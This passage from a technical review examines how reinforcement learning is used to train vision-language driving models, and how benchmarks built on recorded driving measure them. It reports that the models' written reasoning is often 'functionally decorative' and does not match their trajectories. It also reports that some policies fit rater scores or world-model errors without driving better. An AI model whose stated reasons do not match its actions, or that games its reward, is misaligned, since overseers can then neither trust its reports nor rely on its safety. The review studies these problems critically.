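Changing the meaning of the text moved the trajectories much less than blanking the cameras did, and this held across models and benchmarks. The tested version of Alpamayo-R1 had been trained with SFT only, while Alpamayo-1.5 had also been trained with RL, so RL does not seem to have created a strong link between the text and the trajectories. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result and describes the reasoning as "functionally decorative". Its tests inserted instructions to brake hard, accelerate aggressively or turn, all for the same scene, and the trajectories stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent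 motion.

These results are strong evidence against treating the text as a reliable account of why the car moved, but weaker evidence that the text has no effect. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and an effect that looks small beside it could still shift the car by half a metre, enough to hit a barricade. The edits also often contradict what the camera images clearly show. If the text describes a clear path and the image shows a pedestrian, ignoring the text is the safe choice. Scenes with two reasonable options, such as waiting behind a parked van or passing it, would be a fairer test of whether the text determines the decision.

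The first study also tested models on edited images. It erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The edits covered 425 objects across three of the models. If a model still mentions the erased object, its text isn't based on the image. If the text changes but the path doesn't, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one. A change in both is harder to interpret, because the new image could have altered the text and the path separately. The study again found only a weak link between the models' reasoning and their driving.

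Under the strictest definition that Foutter and colleagues give of the link between reasoning and action, the image may influence the action only through the text, so replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must always produce a right turn. That seems too strict for driving, since "nudge right" doesn't specify how many centimetres, and that distance has to come from the image. It would also be dangerous while models still invent things, because the car would brake for an imaginary pedestrian in the trace and drive on if the trace missed a real one.

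## Why do some scenes teach the model little?

GRPO compares plans for the same scene with one another, so the model learns nothing from a group of equally good or equally bad plans. On an empty road, all eight sampled plans might keep the lane and score 0.9. If a road worker steps out from behind our barricades, all eight might hit the worker and score 0. In both cases every reward equals the group's average, and the formula for the advantage divides zero by zero. According to *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a paper on language models, standard implementations then set the advantages to zero. For such a group, a KL penalty only pulls the policy back towards its SFT version.

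Suppose that each plan either succeeds or fails, and succeeds with probability $p$. The chance that a group of $G$ plans contains both outcomes is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With eight plans, the chance that their rewards differ is 99% when $p$ is one half, but only 8% when $p$ is 1% or 99%. Useful groups therefore become rarer as the model improves on its training scenes. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reported this for a model that answers questions about driving scenes. Over 500 training steps, the average reward rose from −2.75 to 2.75, and the share of groups with identical rewards reached 100%.

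The paper proposes two remedies. The first would give correct answers more weight on safety-critical questions, but this would do little under standard GRPO. All eight answers to a question get the same weight, so identical answers still earn identical rewards. If the answers differ only in correctness, GRPO cancels the weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The second, a continuous reward, is more promising because it can separate answers that a right-or-wrong check scores the same.

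Driving scores such as PDMS are partly continuous because they measure progress, so plans for an easy road may score slightly differently. But failed plans often get exactly the same score, because a plan that leaves the road gets zero whether it crosses the edge by ten centimetres or three metres.

### Difficulty bias

Near-ties cause a different problem. The table compares two invented groups of four plans. On the empty road, the better plans cover only slightly more distance, scoring 0.81 for progress instead of 0.76. At the roadworks, two of the plans hit the worker.

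| | Empty road | Worker steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.90, 0.90, 0.92, 0.92 | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Advantages in standard GRPO | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Advantages in Dr. GRPO | −0.01, −0.01, +0.01, +0.01 | −0.45, −0.45, +0.45, +0.45 |

Standard GRPO divides differences in reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in each scene. As a result, it pushes the policy towards slightly faster driving on an empty road as hard as it pushes it away from hitting a person. Researchers call this difficulty bias, because the size of the update depends on how hard the scene is for the current policy. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of plans that succeed. A difference in reward therefore counts about five times as much in a scene where 99% of plans succeed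 as in one where half do.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a reward difference of 0.9 counts 45 times as much as a difference of 0.02. Ignoring clipping, its updates move the model in the direction that raises the average reward over all scenes. It doesn't help with groups whose rewards are exactly equal, because their advantages are zero with or without the division.

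### How NoRD recovered from a weak start

*NoRD* tested this difference on a driving model. Researchers at Applied Intuition and two universities deliberately gave their model little SFT, so that it would have to learn mostly through RL. The model starts from the same open VLM as AutoVLA and uses similar action tokens, but outputs no reasoning. After SFT, its PDMS was 76.66.

To see how much RL could learn from each training scene, the researchers sampled eight plans per scene. The plans scored much alike in scenes where the average was at least 0.8, usually simple driving, and in the rare scenes where it was 0.15 or less. Scores varied most where the average was between 0.2 and 0.65. These scenes often needed a sharp turn or another complex manoeuvre, which the model sometimes managed but more often got wrong.

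Standard GRPO and Dr. GRPO both used PDMS as the main reward, with smaller rewards for valid tokens and the right number of them. During standard GRPO, the number of scenes with an average score near 1 grew steadily, but the middle range hardly changed. Dr. GRPO improved the middle range too.

| Training | PDMS | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Progress | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
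| SFT | 76.66 | 96.45 | 86.37 | 71.58 | 90.37 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 77.18 | 91.89 | 90.12 | 80.06 | 80.13 |
| SFT, then Dr. GRPO | 85.62 | 97.56 | 94.92 | 79.30 | 93.53 |

Standard GRPO gained only half a point overall, but its progress score rose by 8.5 points while its time-to-collision score fell by 10.2 and its collision score by 4.6. Difficulty bias could explain this pattern. In easy scenes where every plan is safe, the plans differ mainly in progress, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards magnifies those small differences. A policy trained this way would learn to favor progress everywhere, including where it should slow down. Dr. GRPO made almost the same gain in progress and also improved safety.

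*NoRD* reports that its Dr. GRPO run also used uneven clipping limits and no KL penalty. If the GRPO run differed in these respects, the differences may account for part of the gap. The paper attributes GRPO's failure to combining it with a weak starting policy, and contrasts this with AutoVLA, which gained 8.6 points from standard GRPO after SFT on more data with reasoning. But AutoVLA started at 80.54, only about four points higher. It also trained with a KL penalty and updated only a small set of added weights, either of which could have kept it from trading safety for progress.

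On Waymo's data, the model reached a rater score of 7.709 after SFT on 12,000 examples and RL on 450. This is higher than AutoVLA's score but lower than Poutine's. *NoRD* doesn't report a Waymo score from before RL, so the evidence for Dr. GRPO comes only from NAVSIM.

### Showing the model what went wrong

If every plan fails, changing the formula cannot help, and a better plan has to come from somewhere else. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets one by having a larger model diagnose the failure. Its method, ELF-VLA, first samples eight plans from an eight-billion-parameter model. For each plan with a PDMS below 0.8, a 32-billion-parameter teacher model receives the scene, the failed plan and the human's trajectory. It writes a report on the chosen meta-action, the reasoning, the safety and efficiency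 problems, and how to correct them.

The model answers again with this report in its input. If one of the new plans beats the best of the original eight, it is added to the group as a ninth. In the scene with the road worker, the rewards might change from eight zeros to eight zeros and a 0.9, which gives the new plan a large positive advantage. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that plan without the report, since it won't have a teacher's report when it drives. The model would rarely have written such an answer unaided, so the update gives extra weight to the answer's less likely tokens. Leaving out this extra weight cut the final PDMS from 91.0 to 89.3.

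| What joins the group | PDMS |
|---|---|
| No RL, SFT only | 87.4 |
| Nothing (standard GRPO) | 89.0 |
| The human's trajectory | 89.2 |
| A plan corrected using fixed rules | 89.6 |
| A plan corrected using the teacher's report | 91.0 |

The human's trajectory helped little, although it is usually a good plan. Luo and colleagues think it differs too much from the model's own answers for the model to learn from it easily. A correction in the model's own words is closer to what it might have produced. Using one correction per group also worked better than using two or four, which scored 89.7 and 89.0 respectively.

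The share of training groups in which every plan scored below 0.8 fell from 2.73% with standard GRPO to 1.08% with the teacher's feedback. Even if the groups that account for this drop had all gone from zero to a perfect score, the average would have risen by only 1.65 points, less than the two-point gain on the test scenes. The feedback probably also helped in groups where some plans already succeeded, because the method can add a better plan to those too. All these results come from NAVSIM, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's ability to analyse a scene limits what the model can learn.

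*FIRE-VLA* uses a distance-based reward, which seldom produces exact ties. But if two plans in a group are five metres off and two are six metres off, standard GRPO gives the first two an advantage of +1 and reinforces them despite their large error. For groups with low and similar rewards, the method therefore adds a second training signal from a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the same model rather than a larger one. The teacher is given the human's future trajectory, and the model in training learns to match the teacher's token probabilities.

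In 484 of 6,019 scenes, the four plans sampled after SFT were all similarly poor. The count was 784 after standard GRPO and 674 with the added signal. Standard GRPO left more such scenes than SFT, even though it raised the average reward. Part of the increase may come from the definition, which requires low variety as well as low reward, so the count can rise merely because a policy's plans have become more alike. Each method was also trained only once, so how much of the difference is due to chance is unknown.

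### Making the plans in a group differ

If a policy's eight sampled plans are near-copies of one another, they will tend to get similar scores, even in a scene with several reasonable options. Lu and colleagues designed their method, DIAL, to prevent this. During SFT, a program labels each human trajectory with one of eight driving intents: cruise, accelerate, decelerate, turn left, turn right, change lane left, change lane right, or make a U-turn. The flow-matching generator learns to produce a plan for a given label. Training sometimes omits the label, so the generator also learns to plan without one. When generating a plan, it combines its predictions with and without the label to strengthen the label's effect.

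For RL, the generator produces two plans for each of eight intents and puts all 16 into one group. At the roadworks, the group would include braking, keeping speed and changing lane, and the raters' scores could distinguish between them. On the road, a small classifier chooses the intent.

Lu and colleagues compared this with groups of 16 plans that all shared one intent. The rater score before RL was 7.696.

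| Intent of the 16 plans | Best rater score during RL |
|---|---|
| The human driver's | 7.783 |
| The classifier's choice | 7.864 |
| That of the highest-rated trajectory | 7.728 |
| One chosen at random | 7.992 |
| All eight, two plans each | 8.211 |

Every single-intent run got worse again before training ended. When the classifier chose the intent, the score on the training scenes kept rising to 8.156 while the score on held-out scenes fell, so the policy was fitting the training raters' scores without driving better on other scenes. Random intents produced more than half of DIAL's gain even though the plans in each group shared one intent, so variety across training steps seems to help as well as variety within a group. Choosing each run's best checkpoint on the test sequences also favours runs that fluctuate.

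Plans can also differ in ways that teach the policy little. After training with the highest-rated intent, plans for the eight intents were on average 7.08 metres apart, compared with 4.17 metres for DIAL, but their scores varied less than DIAL's. For example, a U-turn on a motorway adds distance between plans, but the comparison is easy. Yang and colleagues use the term "reward-relevant diversity" for useful differences, which are those the reward can reliably distinguish.

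Huang, She and colleagues (2026), in *Factor Drive*, look for variety in the reasoning instead. Their model, FactorDrive, uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which the policy proposes several next steps in its reasoning and each becomes a branch. The search completes some branches into full answers, scores the planned trajectories, and passes each score back to the steps that led to it. It then explores the branches that have scored well more than the others. The best answer joins a group of ordinary rollouts, and if it scores highly enough, the program stores it to avoid repeating the compute-heavy search for that scene.

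The other seven places go to the policy's most probable answers. This makes the group less varied, but the purpose is to give bad plans with a high probability a negative advantage, which makes them less likely.

PDMS was 88.4 before RL, 90.7 with standard GRPO and 91.0 with the search. The share of plans that stay on the road rose by 0.4 points, but the time-to-collision score fell by 0.1. Without repeated training runs, the search's 0.3-point gain in PDMS over standard GRPO is weak evidence that searching for better reasoning is worthwhile.

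### Choosing which scenes to train on

Developers can also leave out groups or scenes that teach the model little. *SCORP* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a diffusion model, rather than a VLM, that plans for several connected vehicles at once. Its version of GRPO checks how much the rewards in each group vary, skips groups with almost no variation, and changes how it normalises the rest. This prevents a tiny standard deviation from inflating a trivial difference. It also discards groups in which every plan fails, so the model still learns nothing from the hardest scenes. The planner beat strong alternatives by 10% to 28% on the main safety measures, but the comparison is between complete systems, so it does not isolate the effect of skipping groups.

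Choosing the scenes before RL starts saves the cost of sampling plans that training would ignore. The published methods use different tests:

- **NoRD** drops scenes in which a car that simply kept its speed and direction would end up within 20 centimetres of the human. It then balances left turns, right turns and straight driving.
- **ELF-VLA** samples several plans per scene from the SFT model and drops scenes where they all do well. This leaves 24,000 of 85,000 scenes.
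- **FactorDrive** runs the SFT model once per scene and keeps the 4,910 NAVSIM scenes with a PDMS below 0.8.

Luo and colleagues' model scored 91.0 with the 24,000 selected scenes, 88.9 with 24,000 random ones and 89.1 with all 85,000. More than tripling the number of unselected scenes raised the score by only 0.2. But the 91.0 run also used the teacher's feedback, so the selected scenes did not produce that score alone.

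A selection made before RL also goes out of date. A scene that is hard for the SFT model may be easy after a thousand steps, and will then produce the near-ties the selection was meant to avoid.

For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's researchers looked for scenes where the model's probabilities conflict with the rewards. They sampled several plans per scene and compared the model's probabilities for them with probabilities computed from the rewards, using the same exponential weighting as in Alpamayo-R1's version of GRPO. Suppose the model puts 85% of its probability on a plan that hits the barricades and 5% on each of three safe ones. The reward-based probabilities are almost entirely on the safe plans, so the large difference puts the scene in the training data. The researchers added a similar number of random scenes to keep training stable.

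This test finds confident mistakes, which a test based only on the spread of rewards would not distinguish from other mixed results. However, it can also select scenes that teach the model nothing. If all four plans score 0.9, the reward assigns 25% to each, which again differs greatly from the model's 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, but every advantage is zero. Also requiring some spread in the rewards would exclude such scenes.

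### New manoeuvres or better use of old ones?

NoRD may already have been capable of some of the sharp turns and lane changes it learned with Dr. GRPO. In the scenes that improved most, the eight plans had very different scores before RL, so the SFT model already drove well in some attempts at some of those scenes. RL seems to have made the successful attempts more common.

Comparing one attempt with the best of several, as researchers did with maths models, can test whether RL adds new manoeuvres. If it does, the score for the best of several plans should rise, not only the score for a single plan.

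| Model and test | One plan | Best of several |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL before RL, Waymo rater score | 4.387 | 6.617 (of 16) |
| DIAL after RL, Waymo rater score | 4.500 | 6.540 (of 16) |
| AutoVLA after RL, PDMS | 89.1 | 92.1 (of 6) |
| NoRD after RL, PDMS | 85.6 | 92.4 (of 6) |

DIAL is the only one of these with figures from before and after RL, and they show no sign of new manoeuvres. After RL, the score for a single sampled plan rose slightly and the score for the best of 16 fell slightly. Lu and colleagues describe this as the expected trade-off of concentrating on better plans. Both changes are small, and these sampled plans score far below the plans DIAL chooses in normal use, where RL raised the score by half a point.

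The NAVSIM figures show how much a policy could gain by choosing better among the plans it already produces. NoRD's single plan scores 3.5 points below AutoVLA's, but the best of its six plans scores slightly above AutoVLA's best. If NoRD could always pick that plan, it would gain almost seven points without learning a new manoeuvre. The scoring rule can identify the best plan because it uses data on how other road users moved afterwards, which the car does not have when it plans.

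Changing how the policy samples has a larger effect on the best available plan. DIAL's eight intents raised the score of the best of 128 plans to 9.14 before any RL, which is above the human driver's score. None of the four models without intents had reached that human score. ELF-VLA's corrected plans also go beyond what the policy would normally sample, but their information comes from a larger model that was given the human's trajectory, so this part of the training is closer to imitation than to learning from reward.

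The difference between a new manoeuvre and a very rare one is a matter of degree. If the policy steers safely around the worker once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain that plan, so it is effectively absent from training. A search over thousands of plans would probably still find it.

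## How can a model be trained on the consequences of its own driving?

Most of the RL described so far is open-loop, so the model never sees the view from where its plan would have taken it. Large developers still train this way. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), for example, Xiaomi uses rules to score sampled plans during RL and a closed-loop simulator for testing.

Closed-loop training, usually in a simulator, lets the model practise recovering from its own errors. If the car drifts towards our barricades, the model has to steer back and is rewarded if it succeeds. Other road users can respond to the car, so a driver in the next lane may brake or close the gap when it pulls out. Training can also penalise a mistake whose effect comes late, such as entering the roadworks so fast that the car crashes ten seconds later, which is outside the four seconds that NAVSIM scores.

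Training in a simulator takes a lot of computation because the simulator has to render new images for every decision, and a large model has to process them. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *CLEAR* that one copy of the CARLA simulator takes about 6 GB of graphics memory and often crashes during training. Rewards are also scarcer. Open-loop RL gets a score for every answer, whereas a simulated drive may require many answers before the car arrives or crashes, and the training algorithm must then determine which answers affected the outcome.

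GRPO is also harder to use in closed-loop training, because it compares a group of drives that the simulator has to start from an identical moment. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not synchronise several copies of CARLA well enough to do this, so *MindDrive* uses PPO, whose critic lets it learn from a single attempt.

### MindDrive: trial and error with decisions in words

MindDrive, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Xiaomi, has a language model with half a billion parameters and two sets of added weights. With the first set, the model is a "decision expert" that chooses one of seven speed actions, such as "slow down", and one of six path actions, such as "change lane left". With the second, it is an "action expert" that turns that choice into a trajectory. Both experts first learn by imitation, and RL then adjusts only the decision expert.

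Trials are more useful when the model explores by varying its decision in words rather than its trajectory. Small random changes to a trajectory mostly produce wobbly versions of the same manoeuvre, but sampling "change lane left" instead of "follow lane" produces a different one, which the action expert has already learned to carry out smoothly.

Each drive earns +1 if the car reaches its destination. It earns −1, and ends, if the car hits something, runs a red light, ignores a stop sign, or leaves the road or strays more than 30 metres from the route. All other steps earn 0. With Fu and colleagues' settings, the advantage of a decision works out as

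$$A_t=\gamma^{\,n}\,r_{\text{end}}-V(s_t)$$

where $r_{\text{end}}$ is the final reward, $n$ is the number of decisions still to come before it, $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction at that moment, and $\gamma=0.99$ slightly discounts later rewards.

Suppose the car chooses "maintain fast speed" on the way to the roadworks and hits a barricade 20 decisions later. If the critic predicted 0.3 at the time of the choice, the advantage is −0.82 − 0.3 = −1.12. By the last decision, the critic may already predict −0.8, so that decision's advantage is only −0.2. The early choice is rightly penalized more than the last one, but every harmless decision made before the critic's prediction fell is also penalized more.

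For training, Fu and colleagues chose 44 routes that the imitation-trained model usually failed but could complete with some sampled decisions. They ran 24 copies of CARLA for about 24 hours. They stored a compact encoding of each image so that later training did not have to process the images again.

They tested the model on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. The benchmark's driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Its success rate is the share of routes the car finishes in time without any infraction.

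| Training | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 75.85 | 49.30% |
| Imitation, then RL | 78.04 | 55.09% |
| RL that penalises only collisions | 75.41 | 50.70% |
| RL without the KL penalty | 74.73 | 46.73% |
| RL with too many rounds of driving | 73.69 | 45.12% |

The last two versions drove worse than the model did before RL. Two rounds of driving on each route worked best. With one round, the critic's predictions were too inaccurate, and with more than two, the policy probably fitted its recent experience and lost earlier skills. Because the gain depends so much on the settings, it is less convincing than it looks from the top two rows.

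The 44 training routes also appear to be among the 220 test routes, because the paper's separate scores for them and for the "other routes" roughly combine to give the overall scores. On the other routes, the success rate still rose from 54.7% to 59.4%, so most of the improvement in success does not depend on the overlap. The driving score on those routes rose by only 1.1 points.

The imitation-trained model's driving score rose from 68.11 to 75.85 when it followed its own meta-actions instead of plain navigation commands. This gain was more than three times the gain from RL.

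### CLEAR: correcting the path the model proposes

Shi and colleagues, at Qualcomm, explore small changes to the trajectory itself. They start with a model of about one billion parameters that has learned from 3.1 million examples of expert driving to propose a path and a speed. Their method, CLEAR, reads off the path's sideways position $\hat y_k$ at four fixed distances ahead, and the target speed $\hat v$. A small network then samples a correction to each of these five numbers:

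$$y_k=\mathrm{clip}(\hat y_k+\Delta y_k),\qquad v=\mathrm{clip}(\hat v+\Delta v)$$

Here clipping keeps the results within set limits. If the proposed path clears the barricades by 20 centimetres, a correction of 30 centimetres to the right widens the gap to 50 centimetres. A conventional controller then calculates the steering, throttle and brake. PPO treats the controller as part of the simulated world, so it needs only the correction the network sampled and the reward that followed.

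The network can either correct the path that the model proposes or output steering and braking directly. Corrections start from a reasonable plan, and a correction of zero leaves that plan unchanged. Direct control discards the path that the model learned to propose, so the network has to learn again how turning the wheel moves the car. Shi and colleagues tested both designs on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes that are one to two kilometres long and contain 5 to 21 dangerous situations each. Imitation alone scored 18.43, direct control 33.91 and corrections 39.89, so RL added over 15 points even with the weaker design.

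The reward at each step is

$$r_t=\text{RC}_t\times\prod p_t-P$$

where $\text{RC}_t$ measures progress along the route, each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for lesser faults, and $P$ is a penalty for serious ones, such as a collision or running a red light, which also end the drive. The policy therefore gets feedback throughout the drive, while MindDrive's has to wait for the end.

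CLEAR also uses far more simulation. Shi and colleagues ran 64 copies of CARLA on 32 older graphics cards and kept the driving model on eight newer ones, so the simulator and the model did not compete for memory. Training took about six days.

| Training | Driving score on longest6 v2 | Routes completed without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18.43 | 0% |
| RL, 10 million samples | 12.72 | 0% |
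| RL, 40 million samples | 25.31 | 13.9% |
| RL, 100 million samples | 39.89 | 25.0% |

With ten million samples, RL made the model worse. The larger runs also used batches up to 16 times as large, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from the extra driving.

The gain nearly disappears on Bench2Drive, where routes average only 150 metres. SimLingo, an imitation-trained model, scored 85.1 with 67.3% success, and CLEAR, which uses the same underlying VLM, scored 85.9 with 68.2%. *Learning from Mistakes* got only 64.84% success from SimLingo's official code, so two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than CLEAR's gain in success. There were also large changes in both directions that don't show in the averages. Success rose from 53.3% to 69.0% in situations that require giving way, but fell from 82.5% to 67.9% with traffic signs and from 88.3% to 83.4% with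 emergency braking.

Theory predicts that closed-loop training helps most on longer routes, because small errors have more time to accumulate. But the reward was also designed to have the same optimum as the longest6 metric, which could account for part of the larger gain on longest6.

CLEAR provides little evidence on whether such training improves reasoning, because Shi and colleagues froze the vision encoder and the language model during RL and turned off the written output to save computation. If the frozen model's internal features do not represent a barricade, the small network cannot correct for it.

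### Replaying the images but not the memory

*Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory*, from NVIDIA and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, presents AD-Memo, a model that writes short notes about important road users and rereads them at later steps. At an all-way stop, for instance, the current images may show two stationary cars but not which arrived first. A note such as "left car arrives at the crossing" preserves that information, so the model doesn't have to process many old images.

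SFT trains the model with correct notes, but on the road it has to rely on notes it wrote itself. One false note can cause errors in later decisions and notes, just as a small steering error leads to unfamiliar views. During RL, the researchers therefore give the model its own earlier notes, while the images and the car's past positions come from the recording. They call this "semi-closed-loop" RL. It avoids CARLA's unrealistic images and the heavy computation and errors of simulators that reconstruct real streets.

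The arrangement also makes credit assignment easier. A planned trajectory cannot affect the next recorded image, so training judges it only by its own distance from the human's path. A note can affect everything that follows. For a recording with $n$ steps, the return for the note written at step $j$ is

$$G_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n}r_k+0.5\,q$$

where $r_k$ is the driving reward at step $k$, and $q$ is 1 if the model correctly answers a multiple-choice question about the drive at the end. The model doesn't know the question while driving, so it has to note whatever might matter. As in GRPO, training compares these returns across several attempts at the same recording.

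| Training, tested at all-way stops | Average distance from the human's path | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, SFT | 2.19 m | 33.8% |
| No memory, SFT then RL | 1.95 m | 35.3% |
| Memory, SFT | 2.12 m | 46.0% |
| Memory, SFT then GRPO with one score per drive | 2.11 m | 48.2% |
| Memory, SFT then RL with separate credit | 1.87 m | 51.7% |

GRPO with one score for the whole drive barely improved the driving, while separate credit cut the average distance by 0.25 metres. This is good evidence for assigning credit according to what each output can affect. But RL improved the model without memory almost as much, so the notes account for only a small part of the improvement. The notes helped much more with answering questions. The SFT model answered 89.5% correctly when it received accurate reference notes, so the notes could still be much better.

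On a broader set of driving scenes, RL also reduced the average distance from 2.01 to 1.86 metres, but the best of six plans got slightly worse and the answers did not improve. Because the images do not change in response to the plan, AD-Memo is never trained to recover from its own steering errors.

### Training in imagined worlds

A world model is a network that predicts, often as video, how a scene will develop if the car follows a given plan. It can turn a recorded scene into a simulator, so nobody has to build the streets and program the traffic. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses one to create closed-loop training scenes from NAVSIM recordings and fine-tunes a driving policy in them with online RL. It reports fewer collisions, more completed scenarios and better time-to-collision than leading end-to-end policies. But the test scenes, based on NAVSIM's test recordings, appear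 to come from the same world model, so the policy could have learned to exploit model errors that are also present in the test.

One such error could make dangerous driving look safe. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that ordinary driving datasets contain almost no crashes, because the drivers got out of nearly every dangerous situation in time. A world model trained only on such data may therefore predict that dangerous situations end well.

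The researchers gave two existing world models, Vista and GEM, the view half a second before each of 100 real crashes, along with the path the camera car took. Most of the resulting videos showed no crash. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished or sped away. More often, the camera car left its given path, or the two vehicles moved at the same speed so that the gap never closed.

The researchers then trained their own model on routine driving and about 6,200 clips of real crashes, giving more weight to errors in the parts of the image that contain other road users. The new model showed a collision in 86% of the crash scenes, with image quality similar to or better than that of the other two.

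To illustrate the effect on RL, suppose any plan scores 0 if the imagined drive has a collision. Otherwise, a reckless plan scores 1 and a careful plan scores 0.9. The last two columns apply the measured rates to these invented scores.

| World model | Shows a crash that really happened | Shows a crash in safe driving | Average score, reckless plan | Average score, careful plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
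| Vista | 9% | 2% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Corrected model | 86% | 8% | 0.14 | 0.83 |

With Vista, RL would reinforce the reckless plan even if the video looked realistic. But the corrected model produces more false alarms, which could make a policy somewhat too cautious.

In an ablation, the researchers removed the extra weight on other road users, prescribed how a vehicle or pedestrian should move, and compared the generated video with the instruction. Without the extra weight, the road users followed their prescribed paths less closely, especially the pedestrians. This ablation tests whether the model follows instructions, not whether it predicts a crash unaided, so it does not show how much the weighting contributed to the 86%. The crash videos may account for most of that improvement.

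The researchers used the corrected model to choose between finished plans, not for RL. In 200 NAVSIM scenes where exactly one of two plans succeeded, the plans chosen with Vista had a PDMS of 63.7 out of 100, and those chosen with the corrected model had 78.3. Perfect choices would have given 95.9. In six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, the corrected model selected braking at every decision point after the dummy had started to cross, while Vista selected it at 30% of them. Better predictions led to better choices, but a policy trained with RL would have far more chances to find plans that the world model wrongly shows as safe.

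Yang and colleagues argue that a world model for policy training should above all get behaviour right, including collisions, progress, traffic violations and the reactions of other road users. If other cars always make way, the policy learns to force its way into gaps. If they never react, it learns to avoid ordinary merges that depend on another driver slowing slightly.

### Learning from takeovers

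Another way to find a policy's failures is to record when a safety driver has to take over. A takeover shows where the policy went wrong and how a better driver handled the same situation. *Learning from Mistakes* introduces TakeVLA, a training method based on these takeovers. In its experiments, the takeovers come from PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver in the CARLA simulator with access to exact data on the surrounding traffic, although Yang and colleagues describe them as human.

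PDM-Lite takes over for 2.5 seconds if the policy fails to slow down behind another vehicle, is about to crash within a second, or gets stuck in dense traffic. The policy then learns in two steps:

- **SFT**: The policy copies how PDM-Lite drove. For the second before the takeover there is no expert driving to copy, so the policy learns only a suitable warning, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". The aim is to make it react earlier next time.
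- **RL**: The policy samples eight answers for a takeover scene, and a simple simulator without images follows each for two seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Answers lose reward for distance from PDM-Lite's path and for collisions, and GRPO compares them.

The improved policy then drives again, and its new failures are used in the next round of training. The training situations therefore come from the policy's own closed-loop driving, although the RL step uses no new images.

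| Stage | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, before takeover training | 84.79 | 64.84% |
| Round one, after SFT | 87.25 | 68.35% |
| Round one, after RL | 87.79 | 68.81% |
| After three rounds | 89.72 | 73.73% |

In the first round, SFT added 2.46 points by showing the policy how to handle its own failures, and RL added 0.54. RL also raised the average time to collision from 7.99 to 8.16 seconds. Removing the collision penalty lowered it to 7.54, so the penalty seems to make the policy keep a larger safety margin. With human takeovers, the corrections would be less consistent, and developers would have to reconstruct the positions of other road users from sensor data.

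### Is closed-loop RL worth the cost?

CLEAR's result on long routes is the strongest evidence for this kind of training. Imitation completed none of the 36 routes without failure, while RL completed a quarter of them. On Bench2Drive, the driving score rose by 2.2 points for MindDrive and 0.8 for CLEAR. MindDrive still scored slightly below the SFT-only version of AutoVLA, which had a driving score of 78.84 and a success rate of 57.73%. AutoVLA's language model is six times larger, so this comparison isn't evidence against RL, but it shows that a stronger starting model can matter more than a day of RL in simulation.

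Open-loop RL gave AutoVLA and NoRD gains of almost nine points on NAVSIM without rendering. These points are not comparable with Bench2Drive's, and NAVSIM does not test whether a car can recover from its own errors. A fair comparison would train one model from the same starting point with open-loop and closed-loop RL, using equal compute, and then have both versions drive in a simulator that neither had trained in. None of the MindDrive, CLEAR and TakeVLA papers includes such an experiment.

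Until someone runs that experiment, TakeVLA's approach looks like the best use of compute for short routes. It uses the simulator mainly to find the policy's failures, then corrects them with SFT and brief RL that needs little compute. On routes of a kilometre or more, the policy may reach too many different situations for an expert to correct one at a time, and CLEAR's large gain there is a good reason to use full simulation despite the extra compute.

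## What do scores on recorded driving measure?

Most of the gains reported for these models were measured on three benchmarks built on recorded driving: nuScenes, Waymo's end-to-end dataset and NAVSIM. Tests on recordings are easy to run and repeatable, and they use real camera images. But the model never controls the car, so each benchmark needs some other way to judge its plans, and the three do this differently.

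### nuScenes: distance from one human path

Researchers created nuScenes for perception tasks such as detecting objects, and only later used it to test planning. A model such as Drive-R1 gets six camera images covering all directions, the car's positions over the last two seconds, its speed, acceleration and steering, and a goal such as "left". It plans six waypoints for the next three seconds. The main scores are the average distance from the human driver's path and the collision rate.

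Among the post-trained models that Yang and colleagues list, the average distance from the human's path ranges from 0.19 metres for AutoDrive-R² to 0.44 metres for ExploreVLA. Distance and collision rate can rank models differently. VDRive, another VLM-based planner, stays closer to the human's path than AutoDrive-P³ (0.29 metres against 0.33), but its collision rate is three times as high (0.18% against 0.06%). Small differences may also come from the scoring code. nuScenes has no standard planning metric, and *NAVSIM* reports that research groups wrote their own versions, which don't always agree.

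### How past motion gives the answer away

About 75% of nuScenes scenes involve simple straight driving, so a model can come close to the human's path by extending the car's recent motion. That motion can also reflect the driver's reaction. If the driver has already begun to brake for the barricades, a model that can't see them can still get the right answer from the deceleration. Many models also receive a direction command derived from the end of the human's path, which reveals a little more about that path.

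In 2023, a small network called AD-MLP, which used the car's motion and no images, matched the best distance scores of the time. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that larger models with access to the car's speed and similar data also relied mainly on those inputs and made little use of camera images. For example, adding the car's motion to the inputs of UniAD, a well-known planner from that period, cut its average distance to the recorded path from 1.03 to 0.46 metres, while its collision rate rose slightly, from 0.31% to 0.37%.

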